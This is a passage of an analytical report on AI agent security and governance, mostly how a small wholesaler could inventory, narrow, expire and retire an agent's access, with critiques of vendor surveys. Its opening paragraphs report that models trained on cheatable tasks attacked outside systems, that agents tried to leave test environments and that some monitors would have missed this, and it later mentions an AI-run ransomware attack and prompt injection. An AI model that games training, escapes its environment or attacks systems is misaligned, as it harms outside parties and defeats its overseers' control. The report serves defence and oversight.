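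Of these cases, this is the best example of accumulated neglect, and it fits the stock-and-flow model of Hydari and colleagues. The backlog grew while new faults outnumbered repairs, and the company reduced it by preventing new faults and repairing existing ones. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and behaved worse than any of the company's released models. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but it used a high concentration of bad tasks, so it can't show how much the few that slipped through contributed.

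After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training. It added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is closed before every test. In Anthropic's later checks, the new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

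### More reviewers and a duty to report

Developers and governments have both added oversight since October. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers from METR now have the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes this but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

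In Anthropic's own search, a first scan of the 481 million records picked out 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, or a team of six nearly 13 years. Anthropic used Claude instead. Using AI this way can let oversight keep up with autonomy, but Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI oversees AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

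Outside reviewers can still help without reading everything, for example by planting incidents and checking whether the automated monitors catch them. This would also show whether the monitors were getting better or worse as agents did more.

On 10 November Infobae reported that the Australian government had accepted all the recommendations of its review of the Medicare case, including a duty to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by AI systems. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* adds that a new regulator will be able to impose heavy penalties, under a law the government wants to put to parliament next year. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting, and admitted that for now they decide for themselves whether to report. The announcement didn't set deadlines or define when a system is out of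 control. A duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have removed most of OpenAI's 30-day delay, but wouldn't have shortened the 53 days before discovery.

### From a developer's tests to a firm's mailbox

Incidents in tests and training are imperfect evidence about ordinary business deployments. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into something, their usual safeguards were off, and the company ran such tests many thousands of times. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The Medicare agent is a closer comparison because it was doing ordinary research, but OpenAI was still training it. OpenAI's long-running model was doing real work for employees, but it was unreleased and was being used by the company that built it. The wholesaler cannot estimate from these cases how likely its sales-report agent is to misbehave.

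The delays in discovery are probably more informative. Both companies had records of their agents' actions and specialists who could search those records, but they took between 53 days and seven months to find the incidents. About half of Illumio's respondents can't audit every action, so some would have no complete record to search. Their agents are less likely to attack a stranger's network, but if one sent a file to the wrong customer, the mistake might go unnoticed for just as long.

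A small firm has the advantage that its agents do much less. If the wholesaler's agent sends 40 emails a week, somebody could read them all on a Friday afternoon. The firm could limit the emails the agent sends without approval to the number that person has time to read each week. A Friday review would be too late to stop a bad email sent on Monday, but the firm would find out within days and could stop the next one.

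## Do inventories, narrower permissions and retirement reduce the risk?

Besides reading its agent's emails every Friday, the kitchen equipment wholesaler could remove the access that makes a bad email dangerous. In the debt metaphor, this means repaying principal. This kind of clean-up clearly reduces what a hijacked agent can do, and a firm can check that for itself. It is much less certain how far it reduces incidents, because the most striking evidence is a single survey paid for by a company that sells access controls.

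Suppose the wholesaler starts work on its sales-report agent in November. The agent has no owner, but it still has its broad database key, web search and permission to send email without approval. It also logs in to the shared mailbox with the manager's old password, so the firm has never closed his account.

### Finding the agent and naming an owner

An administrator goes through the firm's accounts and finds an agent called "sales-report". Finding it doesn't remove any of its access, so a thief with its key could do just as much as before, but someone has to know about the agent before they can repair it.

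The search might take a small firm an afternoon. Microsoft runs hundreds of thousands of agents internally and finds manual review impractical, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Its product Agent 365 keeps a registry that automatically records each agent's owner, platform and intended users, and flags agents that are ownerless, unused or duplicated. Microsoft says an administrator can then block an agent, delete it or give it a new owner. The product costs $15 per user per month, so a firm that bought it for 40 staff would pay $7,200 a year, probably more than the £3,900 of a clerk's time that the sales-report agent saves. The registry covers only the platforms it supports, so an agent built elsewhere stays hidden.

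Naming the new sales manager as owner makes it less likely that a fault will continue for months because nobody reads the reports. It might take her an hour a month. The step fails if she is an owner in name only. A registry can flag an agent whose creator has left, but it can't show whether the current owner ever looks at it. Garima Tiwari, a product manager on Microsoft's internal roll-out, told Redmond Channel Partner that getting IT, security and business teams to meet every week and decide from the same facts was harder than the technology, which she had expected to be the hardest part.

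### A separate identity and narrower access

While the agent uses the former manager's login, the mail system's records can't show whether he or the agent sent a message. Anyone who steals the password can open everything he could, and the firm can't close his account without breaking the agent. A separate mail account for the agent solves all three problems and takes perhaps two hours to set up. It fails if the administrator copies the old account's permissions to the new one or leaves the old login active.

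Cutting unused access reduces the expected loss far more than the earlier steps do. In the invented example of the database key, the expected loss falls from £22,000 a year to £550.

Organisations can usually remove many unused permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million people with 3.6 billion permissions in their work applications, and finds that they used 4% of those permissions over 90 days. Oso sells software for managing permissions, and its figures describe people rather than agents. The number of unused permissions is a poor measure of danger, because the wholesaler could remove 50 trivial ones and leave the one that gives access to every customer's credit terms.

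The main drawback of narrowing access is that it can break things that rely on it, such as the finance department's agent. Security MEA's *Only 1% of Organizations Have Adopted Just-in-Time Privileged Access* reports a survey of 500 US practitioners by CyberArk, which sells controls on privileged accounts. In it, 66% said traditional access reviews delay projects and 63% said employees bypass controls to move faster. If a firm narrows access without a quick way to request more, employees may therefore move some work to unofficial agents. Narrowing access also leaves in place the permissions that the job needs.

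### Keys that expire and permissions that lapse

If the firm issued a new database key each Monday and set it to expire after four hours, a copy left in an old log or backup would almost always be useless to anyone who found it.

A short-lived key does much less against an intruder who is already inside. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a ransomware attack, documented by the security company Sysdig in June 2026, that an AI agent mostly carried out. When a login failed, the agent worked around it in 31 seconds, so a key that lasted four hours would have given it ample time. But a person had supplied administrator credentials from an earlier breach for the attack, and short-lived ones would probably have expired by then. Short-lived keys also don't prevent prompt injection, because the hidden instruction reaches the agent while its key is valid.

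Short-lived keys need a system to issue them, and if that system fails on a Monday, an agent can't get the key it needs to produce that day's report. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 74% of respondents said standing access for software and agents was necessary to meet expectations of uptime. The most common answer for the biggest barrier to reducing that access was performance or reliability, named by 25%. Short-lived keys can also fail to remove the risk without anyone noticing. The agent has to prove its identity to the system that issues the keys, and if it does so with a permanent secret, the firm still has a permanent secret to protect.

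An expiry date applies to the agent's permission to operate, however often its keys change. The wholesaler could let the agent's right to send email lapse every six months unless its owner renews it. This would stop an agent whose reports nobody reads any more. Renewal takes the owner a few minutes, but if she overlooks the reminder, a report that people still need may not be sent. The expiry date also doesn't help if she renews without checking whether the agent is still needed.

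Temporary exceptions need expiry dates even more. About a quarter of Delinea's respondents said their organisation temporarily disables controls or grants standing access when security conflicts with speed. Gerald Auger, who heads the training company Simply Cyber, says in the report that in practice such controls "will never be re-enabled".

### Switching the agent off

Suppose the new sales manager decides that she doesn't need the report. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days, planning how to reverse the change and checking what depends on the agent. The audit should show the finance agent reading the report every week, but it would miss an agent that reads it only at the end of the financial year. The wholesaler could guard against this by disabling the sales-report agent for a few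 months before deleting it. If anything that relies on the agent fails in that time, the firm can switch it back on.

Retirement removes the exposure only if the firm also revokes the database key, the mailbox login and any tokens that suppliers hold. The attackers who entered Klue used a credential that still worked after its prototype was no longer in use. Only 21% of respondents in Token Security's survey reported a formal process for retiring agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 49% of respondents said they contain a troublesome agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% by terminating the environment it runs in. Terminating the environment stops the agent, but a thief who has copied its key can still use it. The firm must also delete the agent's memory file and old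 reports, which may still hold customer data.

### When an agent's powers change again

A clean-up corrects an agent's permissions only as they are that day. The agent's powers can change afterwards, even if its model and code stay the same, and this authority drift can undo the clean-up.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, published in June, propose a record that makes such changes easier to spot. They start from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps a buyer check for known flaws. Theirs lists an agent's powers as well, including its tools, the scope of its credentials, its memory, its level of autonomy and the actions that need approval. A program then compares each new version of the record with the last one. For the wholesaler, part of the record might have looked like this:

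| Field | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Database credential | All customer records | All customer records |
| Email | Writes drafts | Sends to any address |
| Approval | Manager checks each message | None |
| Owner | Sales manager | Sales manager |

The comparison would flag the changes to email and approval before the new version went into use. A reviewer would see them alongside the unchanged database credential, which makes the new permission to send email so dangerous.

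Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They made up to three random changes to each record, such as adding a tool, removing an approval or turning off logging. The program identified all 33 changes and classified each correctly. The test was easy because the researchers edited the same fields that the program compares, so a miss would have pointed to a bug. They fairly describe the result as complete detection of changes that the record can represent.

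The record contains declared authority, so if the wholesaler's administrator widens the key's permissions and forgets to update the record, the comparison won't show the change. The comparison also doesn't cover what an agent actually does. The study included no live attacks, so it offers no evidence that the method prevents incidents. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that a bill of materials doesn't stop attacks on its own and that incomplete records can hide risks.

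Their risk scores need the same care. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but agreed on which of five risk labels to give an agent only 46% of the time. A firm could use the scores to decide which agents to review first, but shouldn't approve an agent because its label is "moderate". The agents also scored poorly on how well someone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from a document store averaged 21.

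The wholesaler could improve on declarations by generating the record every night from the database's permissions table and the mail system's settings. The wholesaler would then notice if a key's permissions had been widened, even if the administrator had told nobody. It would still miss harm that involves no change in permissions, such as an agent copying the customer table into an open folder.

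### Teleport's 76% and 17%

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) contains the most striking figures in favour of least privilege. Among organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those with least privilege. Teleport, which sells access controls, commissioned a research firm to conduct telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 infrastructure security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. Teleport (2026) claims in the headline of its press release that over-privileged systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher.

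In the survey, 70% of respondents said AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same task. If those respondents are the over-privileged group, the two rates imply an overall incident rate of 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%, or about 58%. That is close to the 59% who said they had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident. So "least privilege" probably means no more access than a person would get, and "incident" probably includes suspicions. By that definition of least privilege, the wholesaler's drive assistant would count as least-privileged when it showed a warehouse worker his supervisor's salary.

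Only 35% of all respondents had a confirmed incident, and another 24% suspected one. A security chief who knows that an AI system has too much access is more likely to suspect it when something breaks, and one who has investigated an incident is more likely to have discovered the excess access. But suspicion alone doesn't explain the gap. Even if every suspected incident came from the over-privileged group, about 42% of that group would have had a confirmed incident, compared with 17% of the other group.

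Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. The least-privilege group contained about 60 organisations, so its true incident rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%, still far below 76%. But other factors were also associated with a higher incident rate.

| Comparison in Teleport's survey | Higher incident rate | Lower incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI access: more than a person's, or no more | 76% | 17% |
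| Industry: financial services, or media and entertainment | 84% | 36% |
| Confidence in the AI deployment: confident, or neutral and not confident | 72% | 33% |
| Reliance on static credentials: high, or low | 67% | 47% |

Heavy AI use probably explains the link between confidence and incidents better than confidence itself does, because organisations that use AI heavily are likely to be both more confident and more exposed. They may also give their systems more access. Teleport suggests something similar about financial firms, which it says are probably further ahead in adopting AI.

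None of the other three factors could by itself explain the least-privilege group's 17% incident rate. If access made no difference within an industry, the group's rate would be an average of industry rates, so it couldn't be lower than the lowest of them, 36%. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 33% for confidence and 47% for static credentials. But a combination of factors could explain the 17%, and so could the number of AI systems, because a firm with two systems has fewer chances of an incident than a firm with 200, whatever access it gives them. Teleport calls access the best single predictor, but it compares the factors one at a time and publishes no analysis that adjusts for the others.

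The survey is therefore decent evidence that generous access and incidents are correlated, but poor evidence that narrowing permissions could cut a firm's risk by more than three quarters. The figures also count organisations with at least one incident, not total incidents, so Teleport's statement that careful organisations have "4.5x fewer incidents" doesn't follow from them.

A better study would follow many organisations for several years. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, says no large studies of this kind compare incident rates between organisations with technically specific security frameworks and those with broader governance. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, he calls the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". He was discussing whole frameworks, not just least privilege,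 but Teleport's one-off survey doesn't fill the gap. Koyejo expects specific technical controls to work, as he says they did when firms began requiring a second proof of identity at login. His admission that the studies are missing carries some weight because he also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study of such controls.

Figures about the causes of breaches have a different weakness, since they cover only organisations that were breached. *State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, finds that weak management of non-human identities was a root cause in 41% of successful identity breaches. But it also finds that only 34% of organisations regularly audit these identities or change their credentials. Weak management is therefore probably also common among organisations that had no breach, so the 41% figure doesn't show how much it raises the risk.

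For now, the better argument for narrow access is based on how attacks work. In Goel's experiment, removing the secrets from the agent's environment stopped the leaks. The experiment didn't measure how often real attackers try to get such secrets, but it does show that removing them works when attackers try.

### How many organisations have made the repairs

Companies that sell identity or access products paid for all the surveys in this table.

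| What respondents reported | Share | Source and sample |
|---|---|---|
| They keep a real-time inventory of agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance (2026) for Strata Identity, 285 responses |
| They can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere | 28% | Same survey |
| They can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit, 228 responses |
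| Their agents use shared service accounts | 43% | Same survey |
| Their agents operate under people's identities | 31% | Same survey |
| They don't know how often agents' credentials change | 33% | Same survey |
| They give agents and other software long-lived credentials | 35% | Delinea, 2,001 respondents |
| They use just-in-time access, granted when a task needs it | 17% | Same survey |
| They have fully implemented just-in-time privileged access | 1% | CyberArk, 500 respondents |

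O'Reilly quotes Delinea's two figures as 34% and 16%, which differ too little from Delinea's own to matter. The gap between Delinea's 17% and CyberArk's 1% is larger, but the companies asked different questions. Delinea asked how organisations give access to agents and other software, while CyberArk asked whether they had fully introduced the method for privileged access in general. Another one in ten of Delinea's respondents didn't know how their organisation grants this access.

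These figures suggest that many firms would get stuck early in the repayment sequence. If a firm's agents share an account, it can't reduce one agent's access without affecting the rest, or revoke its key without stopping them all. An administrator who can't tell an agent from an employee in the logs will also struggle to work out which permissions the agent uses.

Firms give practical reasons for the delay. In Delinea's announcement, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams*, Ordman (2026) reports that 59% lack viable alternatives to standing access. Delinea sells an alternative, so it benefits if readers see this as a shortage of products. The 90% in the title covers any pressure to loosen controls for AI, and only about one respondent in five called the pressure strong. Auger thinks limiting access to the length of a task is realistic for banks with a whole team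 for agents' identities, but not for most other organisations. He would "count it as a win" if those organisations had an inventory of their agents' standing access.

### Starting from the systems worth protecting

Organisations may be unable to keep even an inventory, because the list is out of date almost as soon as somebody finishes it. Microsoft (2026), announcing the general release of Agent 365, concedes that the number of agents is "a moving target". Suppose a firm has 200 agents, creates 20 more each month and takes three months to list the original 200. By then, about 60 agents are missing from the list, nearly a quarter of the total. Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks says in Help Net Security that existing controls are designed for assets that stay the same, but the parts of an AI system keep changing.

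A firm can avoid much of this problem by starting with its most valuable systems. The wholesaler could list its own in five minutes: the customer database, the payments system, the shared mailbox and the salaries folder. Each has a list of accounts with access, which is current because the system uses it to grant access. An unregistered agent's account still appears on that list, and somebody has to explain why it is there.

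O'Reilly similarly advises reviewing agents connected to production databases, sensitive data and secrets. It warns that existing records will be incomplete, although they can reveal access with no clear purpose or owner. If ten of the 200 agents can reach the most valuable systems and each review takes two hours, the firm needs 20 hours to review those ten and 400 to review all 200.

Gartner (2026), the research and advisory company, also argues against treating all agents alike. It says failures are most likely when organisations confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of gaps they discover only after an incident. Waiting for incidents is a damaging way to learn which agents to repair first. Nancy Wang, technology chief of the password company 1Password, would instead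 continuously test agents that can reach sensitive data or production systems, and sample the rest from time to time.

Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) describes how the company ranks its own agents. Those that only retrieve information get light controls, while those that complete tasks or automate work get stricter ones. This seems sensible for preventing damage but too lenient for protecting data, since the wholesaler's drive assistant retrieved the salary list even though it did nothing but retrieve information.

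Starting from valuable systems can also miss agents that matter. An agent that logs in as an employee looks like that employee in the database's list of accounts, and 31% of the organisations in the Aembit survey have such agents. An agent without database access can also pass a hidden instruction to one that has it. After checking the accounts on each valuable system, the wholesaler should therefore find out which other agents, mailboxes and web pages supply text to the agents it found.

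### What Microsoft's clean-up figures measure

Microsoft has published figures on a clean-up of its own systems that it began after serious intrusions. By September 2024 it had removed about 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer areas in its cloud), according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026 and has revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources.

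If both totals count from the start of the programme, Microsoft removed about 670,000 more applications after the first report. Either the early sweep missed nearly half of the applications eventually removed, or unused applications kept accumulating. Both explanations fit Microsoft's conclusion that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

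The figures measure the work done, but Microsoft's summary doesn't report how many unused applications remain, how many of the removed ones gave access to anything valuable, or whether break-ins became less common. The revocations of public access are more informative because an open resource is itself an exposure, though some of those resources may have held nothing sensitive. The programme dealt mainly with ordinary applications and cloud resources, so it isn't a test of whether cleaning up agents reduces risk.

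A company with hundreds of thousands of agents could test whether narrower permissions reduce incidents. It could narrow permissions for a randomly chosen half of its agents this year and for the other half next year, then compare the two groups' incidents during the first year. If 1% of agents normally had an incident each year and narrowing halved that rate, about 4,700 agents in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

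The wholesaler has too few agents to learn this from its own incidents. But it can count the customer records the agent's key opens and run its mailbox test, both before and after the repair.
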